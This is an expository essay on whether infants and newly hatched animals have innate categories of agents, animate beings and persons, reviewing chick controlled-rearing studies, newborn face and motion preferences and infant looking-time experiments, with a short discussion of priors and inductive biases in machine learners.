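# Innate Categories of Agents, Animate Beings and Persons, and Whether Learning Machines Need Them

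## What is meant by an innate category of agents or persons

Developmental psychologists ask whether the human mind starts out with a distinction between things that act and things that move only when something else moves them. Some researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether a learning machine should start out with it too. For example, when a bat hits a ball, the ball flies off, slows down and stays where it stops until something else moves it. To predict its path, an observer needs to know the force and direction of the blow. A dog lying nearby gets up, walks to the gate, finds it shut and goes round through a gap in the hedge. Nothing hit the dog, so to predict its path the observer has to suppose that it can start moving by itself, that it wants something on the far side of the gate, and that a shut gate will change its route but not its destination.

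*Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* describes the division that many developmental psychologists use. External forces move physical things, animate things move on their own, and agents act because of mental states such as beliefs and goals. Adults apply these distinctions without noticing, but researchers disagree about how much of this ability is learned.

### Animate beings, agents and persons

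"Animate" means perceived or classed as a living, self-moving being, so a clockwork mouse may be animate to a cat even though it is not alive. Animacy cues are the perceptible signs that lead a perceiver to class something this way, such as starting to move without a push, changing speed or having a face-like pattern. An agent is something whose behaviour is directed at goals. In studies of infants, "person" just means a human being, but in ethics it means a being to whom we owe the full moral consideration we give one another. We can't determine who is a person in the ethical sense from experiments on what babies expect of people.

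These words overlap so much in daily life that it takes odd cases to separate them. A jellyfish is alive and swims by its own pulsing, so it is animate, but it has no brain and it is doubtful whether it pursues anything. A robot vacuum cleaner covers the floor, steers round chair legs and returns to its charger, which makes it an agent in a thin sense, though it isn't alive. A newborn baby is a person in both senses but does very little that is directed at a goal, although Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, mentions newborns' failed attempts to touch a moving object just beyond their reach. A company has goals and plans, and the law calls it a person, but it is neither a living thing nor a human being, and hardly anyone thinks we owe it what we owe each other.

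Someone who claims that babies have an inborn category of "people" could mean a category of self-moving things, of goal-directed things or of human beings. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, would fit the first category but not the last.

### Three grades of built-in structure

If a baby treats people differently from wooden blocks, the cause could be only a bias in attention. A porch light with a motion sensor turns on for a visitor, a fox or a moving branch without having any concept of them, and a baby's eyes might turn towards face-like patterns in the same way. Such a bias can still matter a great deal because it affects what the baby learns from. A baby who spends the day looking at faces will soon have seen a lot of people's behaviour, and might learn the category from that.

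A category also groups a tall stranger with a small sister, despite their differences in size and colour, so that what the baby learns about one can carry over to the other. It need not include any predictions. A child can sort silver coins from copper ones without knowing anything about what silver does.

*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* summarises the expectations, or predictions, that psychologists credit to infants. Infants expect objects to be solid and permanent, and not to hover in mid-air. They expect agents to have goals and to pursue them consistently and efficiently. The two sets overlap, since infants expect agents to be solid too. On this view, an agent is subject to at least some of the physics of objects and also has goals.

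A baby that has expectations about agents must also have at least a rough category of agents, because it needs some way to pick them out. But a baby could sort agents from other things without predicting what they will do, and it could look longer at faces without sorting anything. An experiment that shows a newborn's preference for face-like patterns is therefore evidence about attention, and does not establish whether the newborn has a category of agents or expectations about them.

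"Category" also implies less than "concept" does as some philosophers use it, because a category in the present sense only has to sort things. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, point out that on some accounts a mental representation is a concept only if the thinker can combine it freely with every other concept, or can reason with it consciously. The early representations that psychologists attribute to infants would meet neither condition.

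### What "innate" means

An innate trait is one that the individual does not acquire by learning. It need not be present at birth, and later experience may change it. The behavioural biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six uses of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted by evolution, unchanging throughout development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. He objected that researchers switch between these meanings, finding a trait at birth and concluding, with no further evidence, that the environment cannot alter it. His work on imprinting, the process by which a young bird becomes attached to a parent, gave evidence against this inference, since traits that appear early often depend heavily on particular features of the surroundings.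 He and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions, cut them to eight, and warned against assuming that the eight properties occur together.

It is hard to keep the different meanings of "innate" apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes questionnaire studies in which lay people called a bird's song innate if it was fixed whatever the bird's environment, and also if it was merely typical of the species. A fairly small sample of scientists answered the same way.

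Three of the properties that people take for innateness turn up constantly in the literature on infants, and each can mislead:

- Early. A five-month-old has been awake for something over a thousand hours, most of them in the company of people. That is enough time to learn a good deal.
- Universal. Everyone everywhere believes that a dropped cup will fall, and everyone has had the chance to find out.
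- Present at birth. Babies can hear in the womb, so a newborn may already have learned something. In the other direction, nobody learns to grow a beard.

An experiment on depth perception shows how a trait can be missing at the first test and still develop without being learned. Eleanor Gibson and her colleagues built a "visual cliff", a raised platform with a visible drop on one side, covered by strong glass so that an animal could walk across safely. They raised rats and cats in the dark and then put them on the platform. The rats avoided the deep side the first time they saw light. The cats at first walked on both sides, but began to avoid the deep side over the next few days as their sight improved, even though every step they had taken on the glass had been safe. Spelke counts this as evidence that depth perception is innate, and it is hard to see what in the cats' experience could have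 taught them to avoid the drop.

The definition is still imprecise. *Innateness* points out that cuts and scratches are unlearned but acquired, and the same would be true of a language we gained by swallowing a pill. The philosopher Richard Samuels defines innate traits as those that psychology cannot explain. He therefore adds that the trait must develop under normal conditions, which excludes a change of personality after a brain injury. His critics reply that nobody has clearly said what counts as "normal".

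Spelke describes a stranger case in the same review. Before mice have any visual experience, cells in the retina produce waves of activity that resemble the flow of images an animal sees when it moves forward. These waves may build or sharpen depth perception. Spelke treats this as a way something innate might develop, but an engineer could fairly call it training on synthetic data.

Cain argues in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* that we can ask what is innate without a finished account of innateness, just as we can ask what we know without a finished theory of knowledge. That seems right for most of the infant evidence, as long as we use "innate" in a single sense.

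### Nativism, empiricism and core knowledge

Nativists and empiricists agree that minds start with something. *In Defense of Nativism*, by Margolis and Laurence, argues that something has to explain why children learn about the world and rocks don't, and quotes W. V. Quine's remark that the behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The two sides disagree about what this starting equipment is like. Margolis and Laurence call it the acquisition base, meaning all the unlearned psychological structures from which all learning ultimately proceeds. Empiricists think it consists mainly of a few general-purpose mechanisms, which work in the same way on faces, grammar and falling cups. Nativists think it also contains many structures specific to particular subjects.

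Empiricism and nativism are the ends of a scale, and a theorist can be more nativist about some subjects than others. Cain places Locke, Hume and, more recently, Jesse Prinz at the empiricist extreme, because they hold that general learning builds all concepts out of perception. The other extreme is the "massive modularity" thesis, which holds that the mind is a collection of evolved devices for particular tasks, including a supposed detector of people who cheat in exchanges. Nativists still accept that learning happens. A nativist about faces agrees that a baby has to learn each new face, but holds that the baby uses different machinery for this than for learning about cups. Margolis and Laurence include even biases in attention among the things that nativists should expect to find in the acquisition base.

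The nativists' best-known argument is the poverty of the stimulus. If a learner's experience is too limited for general-purpose learning to produce the result, the learner must have started with something more specific. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels away from other squirrels and without solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts, they went through the full routine of digging, covering and patting on a bare floor where they could not make a hole. Human evidence is rarely this clear, because nobody can raise a child like that. Critics also reply that general learning may be more powerful than nativists suppose.

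The most influential position between the extremes is core knowledge, the hypothesis that infants have a few inborn systems, each for one kind of thing. Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, proposes three, for objects, number and agents with minds. Spelke proposes six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places these systems between perception and belief, because they work automatically and unconsciously, as perception does, but represent abstract properties that can't be seen, such as the intention behind a reach. She holds that they are functional at birth, last throughout life, and exist in similar form in many other animals. "Functional at birth" is a stronger claim than "innate", so evidence that a system doesn't work at birth would not by itself show that it isn't innate.

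Accounts of core knowledge usually include all three grades of structure. *Cross-linguistic regularities and learner biases reflect "core" mechanics*, for instance, describes core systems as directing attention to categories such as animate actors and representing the principles by which their members behave. The three grades may occur together, but each needs its own evidence.

Spelke's list does not include a system for persons. Her agent system deals with causal power and efficient, goal-directed action, and it applies to hens as readily as to humans. Her social-being system deals with those who share experiences and form lasting bonds, and it may apply to the infant's father or to an animated ball with a cartoon face. A person falls under both, but on her account young infants cannot combine the two systems. The child has to assemble the idea of someone who both acts on the world and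 shares experiences with others, and language is an important means of doing so. If she is right, the category of agents may be innate, but the category of persons is not. *Core morality?* (2023) disputes her account, citing evidence that young infants already understand social goals. That understanding would require them to combine the two systems before ten months, the age at which Spelke thinks they begin to.

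### Priors and inductive biases

The corresponding words for machines are "prior" and "inductive bias". A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. Sometimes one can write it as a probability. Imagine a learner that must decide whether a small brown thing on the grass is an animal or a dead leaf. One learner begins with even odds. Another has a prior of 99 to 1 in favour of leaves. The thing then moves with no visible push, and suppose that this is ten times as likely from an animal as from a leaf, which may after all have caught a draught. The rule for combining the two, Bayes's rule, is a multiplication:

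odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × how many times likelier the evidence is if it is an animal

The even-handed learner now has odds of 10 to 1 for an animal, or about 91 per cent. The leaf-minded learner has odds of 10 to 99, or about 9 per cent. After two more movements of the same kind, each independent of the others, the leaf-minded learner reaches 1,000 to 99, which is also about 91 per cent. Its prior delayed it by only two observations. A prior that enough data can overturn in this way is called soft. A learner that began with odds of zero would have a hard prior, and would still be at zero after a million movements because zero times anything is zero.

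An inductive bias is anything in a learner that makes it favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose a learner has seen dogs, cats and rabbits, which moved by themselves, and balls, cups and stones, which did not. "Furry things move by themselves" and "things with legs move by themselves" both fit every case. The two rules make different predictions about a beetle, which has legs but no fur, and a fur hat, which has fur but no legs, and the data do not settle which rule is right. Whatever makes the learner choose one rule is its inductive bias. Every learner that goes beyond its data has such biases, even a general-purpose one, so the useful question about a machine is which biases it has and how specific they are to agents.

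A designer can put a prior about agents into a machine in several ways:

- Through the architecture, the fixed arrangement of the machine's parts. A network might have a separate channel for each moving thing in a scene, so that it has to follow them one by one.
- Through the choice or order of the training data. The designer might show faces before anything else. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, favour the data route and propose generating synthetic examples on a large scale to give core knowledge to models that handle both images and text.
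- Through extra labels. Someone marks each thing in the training pictures as animate or inanimate, and the network has to predict the mark alongside its main task.
- Through an explicit model of agents, a component that assumes that some things have goals and take cheap routes to them, and that works back from a path to the likely goal.
- Through a hand-written class, a piece of code that defines "person" and states what counts as one.

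These methods differ in how much they build in and in how easily data can change it. Showing a machine faces first is close to giving it a bias in attention. Labels supply a category but no expectations about its members, while an explicit model supplies expectations. Priors from data and labels are normally soft, meaning that further data can revise them. A hand-written class is hard, because no amount of data will admit a member that the definition leaves out. An explicit model is often a mixture, since data can change its estimate of which goal a thing has but not its assumption about whether goals explain what the thing does.

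### Two separate questions

There are two separate questions here. The first is whether human beings and other animals start life with any of this structure for animate beings, agents or persons, and in which grade. The second is whether an artificial learner does better or worse with it built in. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, because the two kinds of learner are in different positions. Cain notes, as a point against radical empiricism, that learning takes time and can be very dangerous when survival depends on what one is learning. That is a reason to expect evolution to supply some knowledge in advance, but it applies much less to a program that can make a million mistakes in simulation. A language model also learns from text by people who already distinguish agents from objects, so it might learn from that text a distinction that a baby has to be born with or discover.

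The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if babies learned the whole distinction from experience, a designer might still build it in to save data or make the machine's behaviour easier to predict. Some arguments about machines don't involve infants at all. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom Luo and colleagues quote, lists "multiple agents" among the things designers should leave out, because he thinks general methods perform best as computing power grows.

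## Newborns, and animals raised without seeing other animals

To find out whether an animal had to learn to notice living things, a researcher needs to know what it has already seen. The surest way is controlled rearing, in which the experimenter determines everything the animal sees before the test. If a chick hatches in the dark and walks towards a face the first time it sees anything, it can't have learned to do so by looking at faces. Eleanor Gibson's experiment with dark-reared rats on the visual cliff used the same logic.

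Nobody can raise a human baby this way. It would mean keeping the baby in darkness, away from people, until the test, which might damage the abilities being tested. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, point out that rodents raised in the dark do not develop a normal visual cortex, so a dark-reared mammal that ignored faces might do so because it sees badly. A newborn baby also can't walk towards what it likes, so experimenters have to measure where it turns its eyes and head, usually after it has spent hours or days among people.

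Domestic chicks can see and walk soon after hatching, and imprinting strongly motivates them to approach things. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes the best-known case of imprinting, in which goslings hatched in Konrad Lorenz's incubator and followed his boots, because geese attach themselves to the first moving thing they see. In a typical experiment, the researcher puts a newly hatched chick midway between two objects or screens, then measures how long it stays near each one, or how far it runs towards each one in a wheel. Chicks with no preference should average 50 per cent of the time or distance for each.

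Raising animals without sight of others doesn't remove all relevant experience. Sound gets into an egg, and Gilbert Gottlieb found that ducklings prefer the calls of their own species because they heard their own calls before hatching. Light is easier to keep out, but some visual preferences appear only in chicks that have had earlier stimulation, such as half an hour on a treadmill in the dark or a few sessions of music. These preferences are still unlearned, because neither experience can teach a chick what a hen looks like.

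### Chicks and faces

The first evidence came from Gabriel Horn's group, which found in the 1980s that chicks reared in the dark approached a stuffed junglefowl hen in preference to a red box. The chicks were equally attracted to a whole hen, a hen with its parts rearranged, and a hen's head on a box. But they preferred the intact hen to a box covered with small pieces of hen pelt in random order. A hen's colour and texture were therefore not enough to explain the chicks' preference for the hen, and the head seemed to matter most.

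Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested whether chicks prefer the head region without having learned to. They covered the wings of one stuffed duck and the head of another, and 10 of 11 chicks ran further towards the duck with the visible head. In a similar test with two stuffed polecats, 7 chicks favoured the one with the visible head and 7 favoured the other. Polecats prey on chickens, so fear may have cancelled the attraction, but with so few chicks the experiment could also have missed a weak preference.

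Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, used human faces instead. Their 40 chicks hatched in the dark and then lived alone in lit cages lined with white paper. The experimenters covered the chicks' eyes whenever they handled them and checked that the drinking water gave no reflection. On the second day of life, each chick could choose between a colour photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled version of it. The two pictures had the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail (spatial frequencies), so a preference for the face could not be due to young eyes seeing one mixture more easily than another. Twenty-nine chicks went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71 per cent of their choosing time beside it. Chicks did not evolve to look for women's faces, so whatever attracted them must be crude enough to fit the faces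 of many species.

Versace and Vallortigara suggested that preferences like these might belong to a core system that helps young social animals deal with their caregivers. They proposed testing this with tortoises, whose hatchlings get no parental care. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) report in *Face detection mechanisms* that tortoise hatchlings prefer face-like patterns too, so finding a mother can't be the whole explanation. Detecting faces would also help a tortoise notice predators.

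### Chicks and movement

When a chick responds to a moving hen, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to the hen's movement or to her shape, colour or texture. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, avoided this problem by using point-light displays. They filmed a walking hen, marked 13 points on her body, mostly at the joints, and showed only those points, as dots on a black screen. Human adults recognise a walking animal at once when they see such a display in motion.

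They hatched 765 chicks in darkness, put each one on a treadmill for half an hour, and then gave it six minutes in a runway with a different display at each end. Each chick made only one comparison, so that about 95 chicks contributed to each result. There were five displays:

- the walking hen
- a "rigid" hen, in which one frozen frame rotated like a solid object
- 13 dots that moved at random
- a "scrambled" hen, in which every dot moved exactly as it did in the walking hen but from a starting place one centimetre away
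- a walking cat

The chicks preferred the walking hen, the scrambled hen and the cat to both the rigid hen and the random dots. They showed no preference between the walking hen and the scrambled hen, or between the walking hen and the cat. Newly hatched chicks are evidently as ready to approach the movement of a cat, a potential predator, as the movement of a hen.

Vallortigara and colleagues think that the chicks respond to semi-rigid motion, in which some points keep a fixed distance from each other and others don't. An animal's ankle, for example, stays the same distance from its knee but not from its hip. This doesn't quite fit their own scrambled hen, because once the dots have shifted, the distance between the knee and ankle dots changes as the leg swings. The chicks may be responding at least partly to the way single dots move. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body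 orientation* notes that people can recognise a walking creature from the dots on its feet alone.

Other experiments replace the animal with a single moving shape. *Life is in motion (through a chick’s eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) describes a study by Mascalzoni and colleagues in which chicks preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that moved only after another object hit it.

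In *A spontaneous gravity prior*, Bliss, Vasas and colleagues (2023) tested whether chicks prefer movement against gravity, reasoning that a stone can fall but only a living thing regularly goes up by itself. They showed chicks hatched in the dark a red circle rising on one screen and an identical circle falling on another. When the circles accelerated as falling objects do, the median chick of 55 spent 60.5 per cent of its time near the rising one. When the circles moved at constant speed, the median chick of 51 spent 63.2 per cent of its time there. To check whether the chicks were just fleeing something that seemed to drop on them, the researchers offered 31 more chicks a choice between a falling circle and a blank screen, and only one chose the blank screen.

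Changes of speed also attract chicks, though not for long. Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, placed each chick in a running wheel between two screens. On one screen a red disc crossed at a steady 4.6 centimetres a second. On the other it crossed at the same average speed, but started slowly, sped up to almost six times its first speed and then slowed. Within a day of hatching, the 88 chicks that moved did 59 per cent of their running towards the disc that changed speed. The researchers kept other chicks in the dark until three days after hatching. The 51 of these that moved did only 49 per cent of their running towards the changing disc. They had not lost interest in the screens, since the older chicks ran further overall.

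The older chicks had seen nothing in the meantime, so experience can't have taught them to lose the preference. It seems to mature and fade on its own schedule, as an innate trait can. The fading is harder to reconcile with Spelke's account of core knowledge, in which the core systems last throughout life. Either this preference isn't part of a core system, or at least one part of that system does not last.

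To find out whether the preference depends on a chick's genes, Versace and colleagues also tested three breeds that one farm had kept apart for 20 years. All three showed the preference on the first day, with no overall difference between breeds. Over the half-hour test, however, it grew stronger in Polverara chicks and stayed level in the other two. In an earlier study with stuffed hens, chicks of different breeds also responded similarly at first but differed in how long they stayed interested. Preferences can also differ by sex. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) showed 240 chicks two point-light hens either facing each other or back to back. Only the females preferred the facing pair, and the effect was small.

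Not every cue that researchers expected to attract newborn animals has done so. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports that chicks did not favour a shape that moved with its front facing forwards, as most animals do, and that females preferred the other shape. Most of these experiments come from one network of researchers. Giorgio Vallortigara co-authored all three studies that found the speed-change preference, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would add more evidence than a fourth study from the same network.

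### Human newborns and faces

Within hours of birth, babies follow a moving face-like pattern with their eyes better than a blank shape, a scrambled face or an upside-down one. Rosa Salva and colleagues gave 13 newborns the same kind of choice they gave their chicks, between a photograph of a face and matching visual noise. The babies, who were between one and five days old, spent 78 per cent of their looking time on the face. The older ones showed no stronger preference than the younger ones, though 13 babies are too few to conclude much about the effect of age.

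The most influential explanation is the two-process account that the psychologists John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991. In their account, an inborn mechanism called CONSPEC turns a newborn's attention towards anything with roughly the layout of a face, which is little more than three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. Through a second mechanism, CONLERN, the baby then learns the details of the faces it sees and comes to tell one person from another. CONSPEC belongs to the older parts of the brain below the cortex, and on this account its influence fades as the cortex takes over. Babies' preference for simple face-like patterns does decline at around two months, and by five months they are more attracted to moving faces with finer detail.

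One objection is that newborns may have learned their preference very quickly. Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?* They showed White babies in France, two to five days old, an adult's face beside a newborn's. The babies strongly preferred the adult's face when both faces were White and upright, but had no preference when the faces were Chinese or when the White faces were upside down. A Chinese adult's face has the same arrangement of eyes and mouth as a White adult's, so an inborn preference for that arrangement can't explain the difference. Damon and colleagues conclude that the babies preferred the kind of face they had got used to.

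This result is compatible with Morton and Johnson's theory, because every picture in the experiment was a face. A mechanism that only separates faces from other things would not make a baby prefer one face to another, and a mechanism that learns the details of faces could have started working in the first two days. But the result does weaken the other evidence from newborns, because a baby who can learn in a few days which adults look familiar might also learn that eyes go above mouths. The evidence from chicks is therefore especially important to the argument, since they had no faces to learn from.

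A fetus has not seen any faces either. At about 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy, Ronga and colleagues (2025) shone patterns of light through women's abdomens and used ultrasound to track the movements of the lens in the fetus's eye. The fetuses moved their eyes more at the two later ages, but they already favoured the face-like pattern at 26 weeks. Members of the team describe the results in *At First Sight*, an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies. Reid and colleagues (2017) found that fetuses in the last third of pregnancy turn their heads towards face-like patterns.

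The fetal studies make rapid learning from faces an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a general preference for top-heavy patterns, which would include faces because two eyes sit above one mouth. Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion found in 2004 that newborns looked longer at patterns with more high-contrast elements in the upper part, whether or not the pattern looked like a face. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* points out that this preference would be enough to draw newborns to faces, since few other things around a cot have that arrangement. Ronga's team did not compare a face-like pattern with one that was merely top-heavy, and they say later research should do so.

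Kobylkov and Vallortigara give several reasons to doubt that top-heaviness is the whole explanation. Chicks prefer schematic faces even when the other pattern has as many features in its upper half, and recordings of newborns' brain activity show no general response to top-heavy patterns. Newborns also lose their preference if experimenters reverse light and dark, so that the eyes become pale spots on a dark face, although the pattern is equally top-heavy. Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue that simple visual properties could explain the results only as a whole set, and no single property has explained them so far. However, a set of simple filters that happens to let faces through would produce much the same behaviour as a mechanism that evolved to find faces, and it is hard to see how preference tests alone could distinguish the two.

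### Human newborns and movement

Newborns respond to point-light displays much as chicks do. According to *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, two-day-old babies prefer a point-light hen to a rigidly moving object and to the same hen upside down, but have no preference between an intact walker and a scrambled one. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the preference for the hen, because babies in a maternity ward have not seen hens. The preference may not last. In an early study, two-month-olds looked equally at a walking figure and a set of moving dots, while four-month-olds preferred an upright figure to an inverted one. Newborns also look longer at an object that starts moving by itself than at one that moves after contact, and they distinguish between objects that change speed in different ways.

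One experiment came out the other way. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, used a single dot and a rule known as the two-thirds power law. When people draw a curve, the hand slows down where the curve is tight and speeds up where it is flat:

speed = a constant × the cube root of the curve's radius

A circle's radius never changes, so the natural speed around it is steady. The ellipse was a little over three times as long as it was wide, and a dot that obeys the rule travels about 3.3 times as fast along its flat sides as round its ends. To make unnatural movements, the researchers swapped the speeds, so that one dot went round the ellipse steadily and another went round the circle speeding up and slowing down. They tested 84 babies and could use the results of 51. Over about a minute, these babies looked at the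 unnatural dot for 26 seconds on average and at the natural one for 21. The effect was small and was clear only in the first half of the test.

The babies looked longer at the unnatural dot on both paths, even though it changed speed on the circle and moved at a steady speed on the ellipse. A preference for changes of speed therefore can't explain the result. Méary and colleagues suggest that the babies may have expected natural movement and looked longer because the dot broke that expectation, or that they may have found the unnatural dot harder to follow.

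The first explanation would make the result agree with the other newborn studies, since babies would be sensitive to natural movement in both. But it exposes a weakness in the method, because researchers take longer looking at a walking hen as attraction to living movement, while longer looking at an unnatural dot can count as surprise. Unless the experimenters say beforehand whether they expect attraction or surprise, either result can support the same conclusion. The chick experiments are less open to this criticism because a chick that walks over to something and stays there is probably not just puzzled by it.

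### How imprinting builds on a crude bias

A chick has an inborn bias to approach whatever has a head and moves like an animal, so it is as ready to approach a cat as a hen. This hardly matters in practice, because the first such thing a chick meets in the nest is nearly always its mother or another chick. The chick stays close, sees the hen repeatedly, and learns what she looks like. After that it follows her and not the cat. Because a hen was reliably present in the nest, chicks did not need to evolve inborn knowledge of what a hen looks like.

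Experiments from the 1980s, which Rosa Salva and colleagues summarise, support this. In some, chicks that had imprinted on an artificial object shifted their preference to a stuffed hen when they were shown one, but chicks that saw the hen first did not later shift to a red box. In others, chicks that had imprinted on a live hen would not then imprint on a rotating cup or a toy windmill. Learning can overcome the bias to some extent, but it is stronger when it agrees with the bias.

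The learned preference can also go beyond what the chick has seen. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) gave chicks an artificial companion of one colour and then tested them with neighbouring colours. Unlike an unbiased learner, the chicks extended their preference unequally in the two directions along the colour range, and they sometimes preferred colours they had never seen. A Bayesian model fitted the results by treating the chicks' inborn preferences as a soft prior that experience updates.

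A chick that has imprinted has something like a category, because it treats a range of new things as companions if they resemble the one it imprinted on. It learned this category, so a chick that imprinted on a pair of boots would have a different one. Similarly, ducklings that have seen nothing are equally attracted to a stuffed adult duck and to stuffed ducklings, but after living with other ducklings they prefer the stuffed ducklings.

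Chicks kept in darkness can still imprint for at least three days, but by then they have lost their preference for changes of speed. Versace and colleagues say nobody yet knows how this loss affects imprinting. The bias may only need to work on the first day, when a chick under a hen will meet her.

### Whether newborns also have a category

The evidence for inborn biases in attention is strong. Chicks that had seen nothing, or at least no faces, showed such biases in tests of different cues, and newborn babies gave similar results. It is less clear whether there is also an inborn category of animate beings. A chick that approaches hens, ducks, cats and human faces might be grouping them as living things, but it might equally have several unconnected detectors, such as one for heads and one for rising objects.

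Preferences for faces, natural movement and self-starting objects occur together, which Versace and Vallortigara take as a sign of a single system. The different timings of the preferences are evidence against this. The preference for changes of speed appears on the first day and is gone by the third, whereas chicks prefer the stuffed hen much more strongly a day after walking in a wheel than two hours after. If both preferences came from one category of animate things, we would expect them to appear and disappear together, although the procedures differed enough that this evidence isn't decisive.

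*Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* describes experiments with older infants in which self-started motion was neither sufficient nor necessary for them to treat an object as having a goal. A newborn's interest in self-starting objects therefore isn't enough to show that it has a category of agents. Interest in point-light walkers isn't enough either, because infants respond to these figures as social partners only much later. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Preferential Attention to Biological Motion* describes a study in which 12-month-olds, but not 9-month-olds, followed a point-light figure's cues about where to look.

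A better test would check whether chicks apply what they learn about one cue to another. Suppose a chick learned that a disc that starts moving by itself leads to warmth. If it then expected warmth from a motionless face, but not from an equally unfamiliar box, it would be treating the disc and the face as the same kind of thing. Chick researchers have mostly tested one cue at a time and measured only which way the chick goes.

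## Looking-time experiments in the first year

Newborns' preferences are evidence about attention, but from about three months researchers can also test what babies expect. They mostly use a method called violation of expectation, in which a baby watches two outcomes of an event, one of which should surprise anyone with a particular expectation. If babies look longer at that outcome, researchers conclude that the babies had the expectation.

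### Woodward's reaching experiment

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment that researchers have copied ever since. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe how it works. A baby of six or nine months faces a small stage with two toys on it, say a bear and a ball. A hand comes in, grasps the bear and stays there. The baby watches this again and again until it loses interest, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenter then swaps the toys behind a screen, and the baby sees two new events:

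- The hand reaches to the same place as before, where it now grasps the ball.
- The hand reaches to the other side of the stage and grasps the bear again.

When the hand goes to the ball, the arm moves as it did before but ends at a different toy. When it goes to the bear, the arm takes a new path to the old toy. A baby who had noticed only the arm's movement should find the reach for the bear more surprising, while a baby who thought the hand was trying to get the bear should find the reach for the ball more surprising. At both ages, babies looked longer when the hand grasped the ball. Five-month-olds did the same, though less strongly.

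Woodward also replaced the hand with a rod or, in another version, a mechanical claw. Babies then looked about equally long at the two events, or longer when the rod or claw went to the old toy in its new place. They also did not look longer at the new toy when the hand wore a glove, or when the back of the hand dropped onto the toy. Woodward concluded that young babies see goals only in human actions they already know.

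Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that the babies may have linked the hand with the toy it ended up on without thinking that the hand moved to get the toy, just as we can know that a train always ends up in Brighton without thinking that it wants to go there.

Another weakness of the comparison between hand and rod is that babies may attend less to rods. In *Early Attention to Animacy* (2021), Hofrichter, Siddiqui and colleagues habituated 11-month-olds to photographs and then removed one thing from each. The babies noticed the change in 28 per cent of trials when a person or animal was removed, and in 14 per cent when it was something like a tree or a cup. Only 26 babies gave usable results, and half of the people and animals were in mid-movement, so something other than animacy could have caused the difference. But if babies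 do attend less to inanimate things, some of Woodward's babies may not have noticed which toy the rod was touching.

### Goals without hands

Woodward's results fitted the view that babies learn about goals from people and later extend the idea to other things. In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) tested this view on five-month-olds, the youngest babies then known to attribute goals to people. They used Woodward's procedure but replaced the hand with a cardboard box that seemed to move by itself. The box went repeatedly to one of two objects, and after the objects swapped places, the babies looked longer when it went to the other object. A box has no face or hands, and the babies are unlikely to have seen one move by itself before, so neither human features nor familiarity can be necessary for babies to attribute a goal.

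Moving by itself is not always enough for babies to attribute a goal to an object. In one study that Biro and colleagues review, babies attributed a goal to a faceless oval object only if it also responded to what happened around it and turned away from one toy before approaching the other. In another, 12-month-olds attributed a goal to a wooden rod that moved by itself and had a visible effect on the toy, but six-month-olds also needed to see the rod reach the same toy in several different ways. A human action does not have to be familiar, either. Six-month-olds attributed a goal to a hand that dropped onto a toy back first, provided that it then moved the toy somewhere else.

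Biro and colleagues compare three explanations of how babies decide what has goals. In "human first" theories, such as Woodward's, the baby looks for a goal only after recognising a human being. In "agent first" theories, the baby needs evidence that a thing moves by itself, whatever it looks like. In their own theory, a baby sees a goal wherever behaviour makes sense as an efficient way to reach some result, without needing either of these steps, and learns from experience that people and self-moving things are the usual sources of such behaviour. Their experiments supported this order of development, since infants at first attributed goals whether or not a thing moved by itself, but soon came to expect things with goals to move by themselves.

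The three theories differ in what might be innate. In a human-first theory with an inborn starting point, it would be a category of human beings. In an agent-first theory, it would be a category of self-moving things. If Biro and colleagues are right, babies could start with expectations about goal-directed behaviour and no separate list of the things that show it. They could then identify agents by checking whether something's behaviour fitted those expectations.

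Babies also expect things that move by themselves to behave differently from inert objects. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, showed babies between five and six and a half months old a box that either moved by itself or moved only when a hand pushed it. The babies were surprised when the inert box reversed direction, stayed still when hit, or stayed in mid-air when released, but not when the self-moving box did these things. Babies still expect agents to be solid, as Saxe and colleagues (2005) showed for people in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*.

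### Expecting agents to be efficient

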